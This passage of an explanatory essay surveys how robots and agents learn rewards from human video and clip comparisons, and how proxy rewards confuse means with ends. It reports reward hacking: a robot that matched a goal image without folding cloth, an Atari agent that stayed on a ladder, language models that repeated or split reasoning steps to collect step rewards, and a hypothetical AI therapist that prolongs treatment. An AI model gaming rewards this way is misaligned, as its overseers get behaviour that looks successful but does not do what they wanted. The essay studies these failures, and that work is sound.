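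Another recent model, *RoboReward*, grades a finished attempt from 1 to 5 and, according to *Dream2Reward* (2026), is trained on videos paired with altered instructions. *ReWiND* introduced backwards videos to models of this kind. *Event2Reward* (2026) takes an instruction, a starting frame, the last few frames and, if there is one, a goal image. Its progress estimate can fall when the scene loses a state that the robot had already achieved. That makes sense if somebody knocks the bowl off the plate, but not if the robot closes a drawer that no longer needs to be open.

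The survey by Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 models of this general kind on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to pick out the good ones. The moment-by-moment scores were more closely related to how far along the attempt was than to whether the required conditions held, and no model's output indicated when the camera had missed the decisive view. One group of tests covers conditions that a robot achieves and later loses. If the instruction were "open the drawer", the corkscrew episode would belong in that group, and a model would do well on it by lowering the person's score.

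### Robots trained on these scores

Ma and colleagues tested VIP on a real robot arm that had to close a drawer, push a bottle, place a toy melon on a plate and fold a towel. The robot learned from 20 demonstrations of each task except the drawer, for which it had 10 demonstrations and 20 failures. The goal was the average embedding of the demonstrations' last frames. One version of the robot imitated all the recorded steps equally, and another gave more weight to the steps that VIP rewarded. Over ten attempts per task, weighting by VIP raised the success rate from 50 to 100 per cent for the drawer, 50 to 90 per cent for the bottle, 10 to 60 per cent for the melon and 20 to 90 per cent for the towel.

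VIP had quite different results in Verghese and Atkeson's experiment. Their own reward uses predicted object motion rather than distance to a goal. They train a network on human videos with the right label in Ego4D and EPIC-KITCHENS to predict how points on the relevant object move from one frame to the next, given the picture and how much of the task's time has passed. The robot gets a reward when the object moves in the predicted direction and nothing when it moves the opposite way.

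A person steered a robot through ten demonstrations of each of three tasks. The robot then practised for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Each combination of task and reward had three separate runs, with 20 test attempts after each run.

| Task | Before practice | After practice with motion prediction | After practice with VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45% | 76.7% | 23.3% |
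| Fold cloth | 45% | 73.3% | 8.3% |
| Wipe counter | 40% | 56.7% | 21.7% |

Practice with VIP's reward made the robot worse at all three tasks. In one cloth-folding run, the robot skipped the first corner, moved its gripper straight to where it should have finished, and stopped. The goal image showed a gripper above a folded cloth, and the robot had matched the gripper's position without folding the cloth. With the microwave, the robot could miss the handle, pull back anyway, and still collect some reward.

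Each figure comes from only three runs, so the results are noisy. For the microwave, the standard deviation across the VIP runs was 32 points. The comparison also favours motion prediction, which had a separate model for each task, while VIP is one general network. The results of the two experiments probably differ because the robot used the score differently. In Ma and colleagues' test, the robot used the score only to choose among steps that a person had already demonstrated. In the later experiment, the robot searched for high scores itself, so it could find situations that scored well for the wrong reason.

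Neither experiment tested an end beyond the last frame. Verghese and Atkeson counted the microwave task as a success once the door was open, and nobody put food in. The robot tests of DVD and Rank2Reward had the same limit. With Rank2Reward, a real arm learned to open a drawer, which a standard imitation method failed to do, but the trial ended with the drawer open. Yang and colleagues also trained a version of Rank2Reward on 20,000 segments of Ego4D, using each segment's last frame as its goal. In four other segments, chosen at random, the scores rose when the goal image was the segment's own last frame and didn't rise consistently when it came from another segment. This suggests that the network can recognise where a segment is heading, but it can't show that the person wanted to arrive there. The team didn't train a robot with this version.

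### If the user supplies the goal

Researchers in this field could fairly answer that none of this is a fault, because they never tried to infer an end from the clip. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), the robot receives the task separately, as an instruction or a goal image, and learns about hands and objects from the human video. Liang, Lin and colleagues' survey also defines a reward model as having two inputs, the task and the evidence. The user knows about the corkscrew, and the network only has to identify what brings a scene closer to the one the user asked for.

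This is a strong answer, especially for VIP. A table of distances between towns is useful to travellers even if it doesn't record why they travel. VIP's training uses frames from all over a clip as goals, so the network doesn't treat the fully open drawer as special. The open drawer becomes the goal only if somebody supplies a picture of it, and they could instead supply a picture of a corkscrew on a counter. With a model such as Robometer, the user could type "get the corkscrew" without mentioning the drawer.

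The experiments support the answer for the tasks they tested. One human video was enough to direct DVD to a task its robot demonstrations didn't include, and goal images raised the success rate on all four of Ma and colleagues' real-world tasks. As with the chopped onion, a robot asked to open a drawer doesn't need to know why the user wants it open.

The answer depends on three conditions, any of which can fail: a person must actually choose the goal, the network must be able to measure nearness to it, and the picture or sentence must represent the same goal for the network as for the person.

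### Long tasks

VIP learned distances between frames from video stretches of at most 150 frames, none of which runs from a whole onion to a guest at the table. If a host supplied a photo of last month's dinner as the goal, the network would have to estimate the distance between a frame of the whole onion and that photo mostly by how similar they look.

Visual similarity to a goal image can mislead even over 12 seconds. Suppose the user's goal image shows a corkscrew on the counter and the drawer shut. The drawer is already shut at the start, so opening it makes the scene look less like the goal. Liang, Lin and colleagues warn that measuring distance to a goal can make a necessary step away from the final arrangement count as a setback. A planner that looks far enough ahead can still choose such a step, but the one in Ma and colleagues' simulated kitchen looked only 12 steps ahead. Clips that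 show the whole errand would help because, unlike the six-second clip, they show an open drawer shortly before a shut drawer and a corkscrew on the counter.

The usual remedy is to split the task and supply a picture or sentence for each part: open the drawer, take the corkscrew, shut the drawer. This works, but the user must then supply the means as well as the end. Some newer models write the list of steps themselves and measure progress along it. Liang, Lin and colleagues note that if the list is wrong, the model gives a smoothly rising score to the wrong procedure.

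The cloth experiment exposed another weakness of using pictures as goals. A goal image shows everything in view, including the gripper, the light and other objects on the table, without marking which part the user cares about. A photograph of last month's dinner shows both the friend and the soup, so a robot could match much of it by making the soup alone.

### Goals that come out of the data

Sometimes no user chooses the goal. Yang and colleagues' version for Ego4D took its goals from the ends of the segments, and their paper presents video as a source of information about which tasks are interesting as well as how to do them. Video is a much safer guide to how to do a task than to which tasks are interesting. If a robot practises unsupervised and picks its targets from the last frames of human clips, its goals will be things like open drawers, chopped onions and hands on taps, in the same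 proportions as the dataset. In EPIC-KITCHENS, the cooks named "open" more often than "close", so a robot using those clips would aim for open drawers more often than shut ones, although most people leave their drawers shut.

A system that infers from clips what people want has no user-supplied goal either. If it uses the clip's last frame as the goal by default, it assumes the answer before using any evidence about the person.

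### Where the annotator cut

Even a user who types an instruction depends on whoever trimmed the training clips, because the network learned from the cuts what a finished task looks like. In the last column of the drawer table, the same person makes the same movements, but the annotator has let the clip run for 12 seconds and might have called it "get corkscrew". The open drawer now has a label of 0.5 instead of 1, and the shut drawer with the corkscrew on the counter has gone from a score of 0 to a label of 1.

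A model that takes instructions can learn from both versions because their captions differ. A model that sees only pictures has no captions to separate them, so if it trains on both, it will learn something like the average. But a collection whose annotators wrote down only the smallest actions has no 12-second version. "Get corkscrew" might then label two seconds of a hand closing on a corkscrew in a drawer that is already open. A user who types those words in front of a shut drawer is asking about a situation that never appears in those clips.

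The cuts can also be in the wrong place. Verghese and Atkeson found that start and end times in large video datasets are not always accurate, and they trimmed away the parts in which the relevant object was out of sight. If the drawer clip, captioned "open drawer", ended two seconds late, the highest label would go to a hand holding a corkscrew over an open drawer.

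## Why comparisons of short clips measure value

A designer who doubts that the last frame of a clip shows the goal can ask people to judge clips instead. In *learning from comparisons*, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one, and a learner then fits a reward that explains many such picks. Developers of chat assistants do much the same with pairs of written answers. People judge a clip partly by what they expect to happen after it, and the usual way of fitting the reward leaves those expectations out, so comparisons are a less direct measure of what people want than they seem.

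### Two accounts of a choice

The usual model, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people compare only the rewards inside the two clips. The sum of the rewards in a clip is its *partial return*, and the model says that

P(A over B) = σ(partial return of A − partial return of B)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a lead of 3 into a probability of about 0.95. The learner adjusts its rewards until these probabilities match people's picks as closely as possible.

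Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that people also count what the clip's last state promises. They call the resulting score the *bootstrapped return*:

r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T₋₁) + V(s_T)

Here s_T is the last state, and V(s_T) is the value the person attaches to it, including the reward in s_T itself. The same logistic function turns the difference between two scores into a probability.

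Suppose a person compares a clip of chopping with a clip of resting. The numbers are invented.

| | Clip A: chopping | Clip B: resting |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during the clip | −1 | 1 |
| Value of the last state | 5 | 0 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 1 |

The person picks A with a probability of σ(3), or about 0.95. A learner that assumes partial return can fit this only through rewards, so it assigns the states in A 3 more reward than those in B. The true difference is −2, so someone who chose by partial return would pick the chopping in A only about 12 per cent of the time. More picks don't correct the error, because they only narrow the learner's estimate around 3.

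### The shortest possible clips

Marklund and colleagues prove that, for clips of a single step, the learned reward is exactly the person's value, give or take a constant. In their theorem, both clips in a pair start from the same state s₀, and they end in different states, s₁ and s₁′. The reward at the start appears on both sides and cancels:

P = σ(r(s₀) + V(s₁) − r(s₀) − V(s₁′)) = σ(V(s₁) − V(s₁′))

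The learner adds up its own reward r̂ over the two states in each clip. The start cancels here too, so it predicts σ(r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′)). The two probabilities agree only if r̂ differs between the two end states by as much as V does. (The paper's general formula for the learner's sum stops before the last state, but the proof includes it. Without it, the two sums would be identical and the learner could learn nothing.)

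This determines the difference between any two states that people compare directly. For other pairs, the learner can add up differences along a chain of comparisons, so the comparisons must link all the states, directly or indirectly. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, people who choose by bootstrapped return, and a learner that can give each state any reward.

The host and the hobbyist each start with a whole onion and compare two clips, one in which the onion is chopped and one in which it is put away for the night. If putting it away has a value of 0 for both cooks, both prefer the chopped onion by 8, and the learner assigns a chopped onion 8 more reward than an onion in the cupboard. This difference is correct for the hobbyist but 9 too high for the host, whose reward for chopping is −1.

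The theorem doesn't require the person's values to be accurate. If the host wrongly expects the friend to come, the learner records that expectation as part of the reward for chopping.

With longer clips, the rewards people see in the clip make up more of the score. Marklund and colleagues note that the learner then recovers a mixture of reward and value, and their three-state example shows that even a small share of value can cause serious failure. The two models make the same predictions if both clips run until no further reward is expected, but a six-second clip of chopping ends well before that point.

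### Whether people count the future

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) begins with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, the car escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the clip that stops before the crash has the higher partial return, though most people presumably wouldn't prefer it.

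To test this, they taught people to steer a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars of play money, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost 1 or 2, and coins and roadblocks changed the cost by 1. The researchers had set these rewards, so they could calculate the partial return of any clip and the value of any square. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people.

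Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more. The rank correlation was at least 0.3, so value influenced choices independently of the rewards shown in the clips.

Knox and colleagues explain this with *regret*, which measures how far each step falls short of the best step available:

regret of a step = V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)

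V\*(s) is the total reward expected from state s under the best plan, and Q\*(s, a) is the total expected if the person first takes action a and then follows the best plan. In this model, people tend to pick the clip with less regret. If the outcome of every action is certain, a clip's regret equals the value of its first state minus its bootstrapped return, calculated with correct values. Regret and bootstrapped return therefore predict the same choices between two clips that start in the same state.

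Regret predicted the participants' choices better than partial return did, with an average error (cross-entropy) of 0.57 against 0.62, while a coin toss would score 0.69. This means regret typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 57 per cent, and partial return about 54 per cent. Both probabilities are modest, partly because people could answer "same", which no model of this kind can predict better than a coin toss.

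The rewards learned from these choices are less worrying than the theorem suggests. With about 180 choices or more, both models led to near-optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often. But Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of pairs specifically to help the partial return model, which did worse than random driving without them. The learned reward could also depend on only six features of a move, which probably limited its ability to reward the van merely for being near the destination. A network that scores video frames is much less constrained.

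### Advantage mistaken for reward

If people choose by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it doesn't recover value. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it recovers an estimate of the *advantage*, which is regret with the sign reversed. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative one. In the host's kitchen, the two mistakes look like this:

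| What the host does | True reward | Value used as reward | Advantage used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chops the onion | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Chops a second onion that the soup doesn't need | −1 | 8 | −1 |
| Gives up after chopping | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Makes the soup | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Feeds the friend | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Value gives a reward of 8 for the unnecessary onion, while advantage gives −1. Knox and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded with the exact advantage has the same best behaviour as one given the true reward. Exact advantage is a case of potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. It also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward shows which action is best. In 100 small grid tasks, a standard learning algorithm needed less practice with an advantage estimated from comparisons than with the true reward.

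However, a learner can behave well in a familiar kitchen without having identified the end. The last column is 0 both for chopping the onion and for feeding the friend, so nobody could tell from it which one the host cares about. Like other shaped rewards, the advantage can also lead to the wrong action in a kitchen where actions have different consequences.

A learner's mistake depends partly on what its reward can represent. When both clips in a pair start from the same state and outcomes are deterministic, people who choose by regret and people who choose by bootstrapped return make identical choices. A learner that can reward only states will learn value from those choices. To represent the advantage, it generally has to reward actions as well. A video model that scores each frame and gives the robot that score as reward is rewarding states, so the theorem about value is more relevant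 to it.

Even a learner that aims at the advantage will make errors, and a constant error is hard to remove. Adding the same amount to every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so people's choices don't determine where zero is. If every step's reward is 0.1 too high, an agent that can walk in a circle will collect reward forever and never finish. If it is 0.1 too low, the agent gets more reward by stopping as soon as it can, even if stopping means failure.

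Knox and colleagues predicted that the most rewarding loop in a task would determine whether an agent tried to finish the task or avoid finishing it. They tested this in 1,080 runs on small grids, using computer-generated choices based on regret. They compared agents that added up the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the difference was in the predicted direction.

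Knox and colleagues address this by adding steps with a reward of 0 after the task ends, which gives the learner a fixed point. This moved the best action's reward closer to 0, but not all the way, and they warn that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing remains common. Collections of trimmed clips would rarely include such steps.

### Fitting goals and beliefs separately

If people choose by bootstrapped return, a learner can fit r and V as two separate functions. Marklund and Van Roy argue that doing so distinguishes what people want from what they believe will happen, even when their beliefs are wrong.

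Two clips that end in the same state show why this could work. In one, the host chops an onion by hand and makes soup, and in the other, the host makes the same soup with ready-chopped onion. The soup leads to the same dinner in both clips, so its value cancels, and a preference for the second clip shows that the host dislikes chopping. Comparing single steps from a shared starting state can't show this, because both steps have the same reward, which cancels.

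Marklund and Van Roy derive the general result from two assumptions. The first is that some reward function captures the person's preferences over whole futures. The second is that the person judges every clip by imagining how it would continue, using the same picture of how the world works and how people will act in it. In that picture, where a clip ends must not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. If both assumptions hold, and functions r and V together account for all the person's preferences between clips, then r is a reward function that ranks whole futures as the person does.

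One experiment tested the idea on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One knew the walls were solid, and the other thought the robot could leave through one wall and come back through the opposite one, so they often made different choices between the same clips. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's choices.

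It needed roughly 15,000 choices to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 600 choices per square, and eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected from 50 people. To make this test harder, Marklund and Van Roy had removed the pairs that ended in the same state. Using only those pairs sped up learning, while larger values slowed it considerably. Useful means have high value and low reward, so they are likely to be among the cases that take more choices to learn.

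The simulated people chose exactly as the learner assumed. Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens with unlimited data when people choose differently from what the learner assumes. The table shows whether the learner learns a reward that ranks plans correctly.

| How people really choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
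|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return, in the last column, is the safest assumption because partial return is the special case in which every value is 0. This assumption fails when people judge each action against the best one and are wrong about which is best. Someone who believes there is a passage through the wall would reward the robot for driving into the wall. The "yes" answers for advantage also hold only as long as actions have the same consequences as now, so they don't separate means from ends.

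The "no" at the bottom left corresponds to the earlier chopping example. Marklund and Van Roy add that the learned reward then depends on which pairs the researchers show. The researchers could make the learner rank a worse action above a better one by repeating pairs in which the worse action happens to lead somewhere promising.

### Changing how people choose

Researchers might also be able to influence which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this without changing the rewards. People's choices moved close to the intended rule when the researchers displayed each clip's partial return or regret, or trained people to use one of them. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some rules and settings. Training didn't always carry over to a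 new task, perhaps because it tired people.

This makes partial return more attractive than it first appears, because the ordinary learner would recover reward if people could learn to judge only what happens inside the clip. But showing people the right totals requires already knowing the reward, and people may find it harder to ignore what chopped onion is for than to ignore the next move in a delivery game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave to future work the study of bootstrapped return, in which people use their own, possibly mistaken, values.

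### Recordings without choices

Passive recordings such as EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D contain no choices between clips, so these results apply to them only by analogy. A cook who chops has in a sense preferred chopping to resting, probably because of what comes later. But the recording doesn't show the resting, and nobody asked the cook to compare the two. Inverse reinforcement learning can take the future into account when explaining the chopping, so it needn't treat value as reward, as a partial return model does. However, actions alone don't determine how to separate the two.

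Marklund and Van Roy suggest that comparisons may need weaker assumptions than recordings of actions do. A person comparing clips sees how things turned out and can report whether that was good, whereas an action shows only what someone tried to do.

Researchers could create the missing choices by paying viewers to compare clips from an existing collection. Those choices would depend on what the viewers want and what they imagine the onion is for. A viewer who assumes dinner is coming would prefer the chopping to the resting, and the learner would then assign the cook's onion the value of a dinner the cook may never have planned.

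## What an agent does when a means is rewarded as an end

Suppose a learned reward gives credit for chopped onion because chopped onion usually leads to dinner. An agent trained on that reward might still make dinner, which is rewarded more, or it might keep chopping onions instead. The outcome depends on how often the agent can reach the means compared with the end, and in some environments a very small error in the reward is enough to stop it from making dinner.

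### Three states

Marklund and colleagues define conflation as a weighted average. Let r be the person's reward and V\* the value of each state under the best plan. A proxy reward r̂ conflates the two if, in every state,

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

for some positive number c, some number k, and some β that is greater than 0 and at most 1. The numbers c and k rescale and shift the proxy, which doesn't affect which plans it favours. β is the *degree of conflation*. At β = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward to one part value. At β = 1 it is the value itself, as in the theorem on one-step comparisons.

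Their example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay".

| State | Reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Reaches the instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise remains | Remains |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Reaches the terminal goal | Remains |
| Terminal goal | M | Returns to the common state | Returns to the common state |

The process never ends, and the person wants the highest average reward per step.

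With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, the best plan is to always move. The agent spends an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others, so it earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. The worst plan is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1 per step. Marklund and colleagues call this outcome *severe misalignment*.

Now suppose the proxy reward is correct in two of the states but gives the instrumental goal a reward of x instead of −1. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns a proxy reward of x per step, while one that keeps going round earns 20 + x every 102 steps. Staying earns more if x is greater than (20 + x)/102, which means any x above about 0.20. A proxy reward one hundredth the size of the terminal goal's is therefore enough to make the agent stay, which lowers its true average reward per step from 0.19 to −1.

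If ε is 1/15, a round takes only 17 steps, and the threshold rises to 1.25. The table also includes the case in which the agent never has to wait. Its last column gives the degree of conflation that makes the agent stay, without assuming that two of the rewards are correct.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state | Average steps per round | Best true average | Agent stays if x is above | Agent stays if β is above |
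|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 102 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 1/15 | 17 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 6.33 | 10 | never stays |

The degrees in the last column are small because the instrumental goal's value is so different from its reward. With ε at 0.01, its reward is 1 lower than the common state's, but its value is about 18.6 higher because the 20 is one step away. At β = 0.1, the proxy puts it 0.1 × 18.6 − 0.9 × 1 ≈ 0.96 above the common state, well over the threshold.

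Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation can make the agent stay at the instrumental goal forever. For any minimum β, this happens if M is large enough and ε is small enough. A smaller β requires a more extreme environment. With M fixed at 20, a β of 0.05 or less never causes the failure, because the instrumental goal's proxy reward is then no higher than the common state's. At β = 1, almost any M is large enough. With ε at 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01, and if M were 1 or less, the trip wouldn't be worth making.

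### A drawer all day, dinner once

Marklund and colleagues think two properties make an environment sensitive to conflating means with ends. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often. Second, some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

In kitchens, the end is often limited while the means can continue indefinitely. A household eats dinner once an evening, however capable the robot is, but the robot can hold a drawer open all day. An open drawer has some value because it gives access to corkscrews and spoons, which help with dinner, but nobody enjoys it for itself. Soup in the pot is similar if the robot is rewarded for states. The robot then receives the proxy reward at every step while the soup sits on the stove, and stops receiving it when the soup is served.

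Other kitchen tasks lack one of the properties. A lit match leads to a lit stove, but it burns out in seconds, so a robot can't collect much reward from any one match. With a large pile of washing-up, the robot can finish one plate and start the next immediately. This matches the last row of the table, where even complete conflation does no harm.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general result to future work. They say their definition is probably too strict for real systems, since a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. They still expect people's anticipation of later rewards to strongly influence what a learner picks up.

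Their hypothetical case outside the kitchen is an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for a minute, then for longer and longer. If a learner rewards each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist gets the most reward by asking for just one minute at every session, indefinitely.

### The ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

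The best-known experimental example is *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), in which agents trained on nine video games without seeing the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a network learned a reward from up to 6,800 comparisons per run. The method assumed that people choose between clips by the total reward in each (the partial return). In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points. The agents also started from expert demonstrations, and they outperformed agents that only imitated the experts in seven of the nine games.

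The team then took the best reward model for each game, stopped updating it, and trained new agents on it from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose during training while the actual score fell sharply.

Marklund and colleagues describe two of these agents. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, and after that it can earn nothing more. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth under the window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped at the suspect and missed, which suggests that the model also rewarded near misses. They count that as a separate error.

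The ladder example probably doesn't come from people choosing clips by what they expect to happen next, although it fits the three-state example well. The frozen reward models appear to have come from the simulated annotator, which counted only the points inside each clip. Ibarz and colleagues suggest another cause, which is that the model was imprecise about when points arrived over short intervals. A choice between clips shows that one of them contained more points, but not which of its 25 steps earned them. Steps that often come just before a reward, such as those near the top of a ladder, could therefore receive part of the credit. If so, a reward learner can reward means even when nobody's choices depend on what happens after the clip.

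Ibarz and colleagues told human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. But in Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent could sometimes earn more learned reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. In Beamrider, however, human feedback produced better play than simulated feedback did. Ibarz and colleagues think this was probably because people were rewarding useful steps.

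Lasting failures occurred only with frozen reward models. Normally, annotators kept receiving clips of the agent's current behaviour, so they could mark down an exploit once it became common. A reward learned from an existing collection of kitchen videos lacks this protection unless someone also reviews the robot's behaviour.

The agents of 2018 were small, but language models have since shown related behaviour. Some developers train models to solve mathematical problems by rewarding each step of the reasoning, which is a means to a correct answer, as well as the answer itself. Models have found easy ways to earn the step rewards. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that these rewards led models to repeat themselves to collect more. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models split simple operations into needless substeps when the average score of their steps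 made up 40 per cent of the reward. When the formula instead divided the reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step.

### Too many keys

In the second well-known experiment, the agent received the correct reward but still pursued the means. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) built mazes containing keys and chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for keys, but opening a chest used up one key.

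The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key was useful. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use at most half of them. Occasionally it headed for the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them.

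Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They suggest that keys are easier to learn about because the agent encounters them more often than it receives a reward. They also acknowledge that other goals might explain the same movements. Collecting unnecessary keys did little harm because it only delayed the reward. But the result means that even a perfect reward learner wouldn't remove the problem. If keys and chests always go together in training, an agent can come to treat keys as the end on its own.

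Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the test with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. Standard training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, produced the same failure until about 10 per cent of the training mazes had plentiful keys. They also proved more generally that an agent pursuing the wrong goal can score close to the maximum if the situations that separate the two goals are rare enough. Training can produce such an agent because it never finds the exact best behaviour.

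Their remedy is to look for mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. When they calculated the best possible score exactly, the most flexible version of this method worked well at every non-zero share of such mazes they tried, down to 1 in 100,000. When they estimated it from the agent's own past scores, the same version did worse on keys and chests than standard training. With so few chests, the agent rarely opened many of them by luck, so the estimates were poor.

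Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a designer can train the agent in these unusual situations and that the reward is correct in them. In the host's kitchen, these would be evenings when the friend cancels or the fridge is already full of chopped onion. A search for "cut onion" would find few clips of such evenings, and those clips wouldn't record what the host wanted.

### The case for paying for steps

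Many engineers deliberately reward steps, because an agent rewarded only for a finished dinner may never produce one by trial and error, and so would have nothing to learn from. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for having descendants but produced people who want food and love. They also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy.

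In robotics, *DenseReward* (2026) supports this view. Its network scores a simulated robot's progress between 0 and 1 after every five actions, and the robot receives that score in addition to a reward for completing the task. Rewarding the level of progress in this way keeps the agent in the three-state example from moving on, but these robots did at least as well as those rewarded only for success.

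The difference probably comes from the limits on the rewards. The developers scaled the progress scores so that their total over an episode was comparable to the reward for success. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the progress scores can add up to at most 1. A robot that hovers just short of the goal at a score of 0.9 receives 0.9, while a robot that finishes receives 1 plus whatever it collected on the way. The robot can also reach the goal in every episode, so it doesn't have to wait long for the next chance.

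These limits depend on having a separate signal for success. A simulator can supply one because someone has programmed it to recognise when the task is finished. A learner that has only clips has to infer this, and it may treat the task as finished once the drawer is open.

### Paying for change

Potential shaping makes rewards impossible to identify from behaviour, but it is useful to a designer for the same reason. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can reward steps without changing which behaviour is best by adding this payment to the true reward:

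γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can be any guess about how promising each state is, and γ is the discount factor.

A robot opens a drawer, holds it open for eight steps, and shuts it again. Φ is 0 when the drawer is shut and 1 when it is open. The table compares three ways of rewarding the robot, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

| Payment for | Opening | Each step held open | Shutting | Discounted total |
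|---|---|---|---|---|
| The level, Φ(s′) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8.65 |
| The plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.09 |
| The discounted change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.99 | −0.01 | −1 | 0 |

If the robot is rewarded for how far open the drawer is, it collects reward at every step the drawer stays open, even when it does nothing useful. If it is rewarded for the change in openness instead, it gets a reward for opening the drawer and an equal penalty for shutting it, which add up to zero without discounting. With discounting, the robot still gains a little by opening the drawer now and shutting it later, because a later penalty counts for less. Multiplying the new openness by the discount factor before subtracting the old one adds a small penalty for each step the drawer stays open, which cancels that gain exactly.

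Before rounding, the 0.09 in the second row is exactly 1 − γ, or one hundredth, of the total for the level. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives this relation for any progress score, and warns that an agent rewarded for the plain change in the score will rush to a state with high progress and stay there instead of completing the task. The leftover reward is small in the drawer example, but the agent can collect it at every step, and the three-state example shows how little reward may be needed to keep it there.

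Using the value V\* as a potential, rather than as a reward, also removes the failure in that example. The designer then rewards the agent for changes in V\*, so staying at the instrumental goal gives only the true reward of −1, while going round still gives 0.19 per step.

Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward for moving between states is guaranteed to be safe. They trace some well-known failures to other kinds of added reward. Marklund and colleagues describe one from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle was rewarded for moving closer to its destination and learned to circle it forever. If each step away had carried a penalty equal to the reward for the step back, a full circle would have added no net reward.

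Many learning algorithms start with an estimate of each action's value and correct it with experience. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that adding the shaping rewards has the same effect as using the potential for the starting estimates. A guess that open drawers are promising can therefore go in those estimates, where experience can correct it, instead of in the reward.

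Newer systems use the same idea. *Event2Reward* adds the discounted change in predicted progress to the environment's reward. For language models, *On Designing Effective RL Reward* tests a version that rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so that adding steps no longer raises the total. This limited how much a model could gain by repeating steps.

All these methods add a hint to a reward that already specifies the end. A learner that starts from clips has no such reward, and a potential can't supply one. For tasks that finish, the guarantee requires the potential to be zero in the final state, so if the change in potential is the robot's only reward, every complete plan earns the same total and the robot has no reason to prefer one over another. Developers can let the final state keep its potential, but then the potential defines the goal, as the progress score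 did for the drawer and the corkscrew.

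## Giving the learner more of the recording

A learner that starts from clips could look to longer recordings, which may show what an action was for. Six more seconds of the drawer clip would have shown the corkscrew. In published tests, though, longer video has rarely helped models work out an action's purpose, partly because of how researchers fed them the video.

### What extra footage can add

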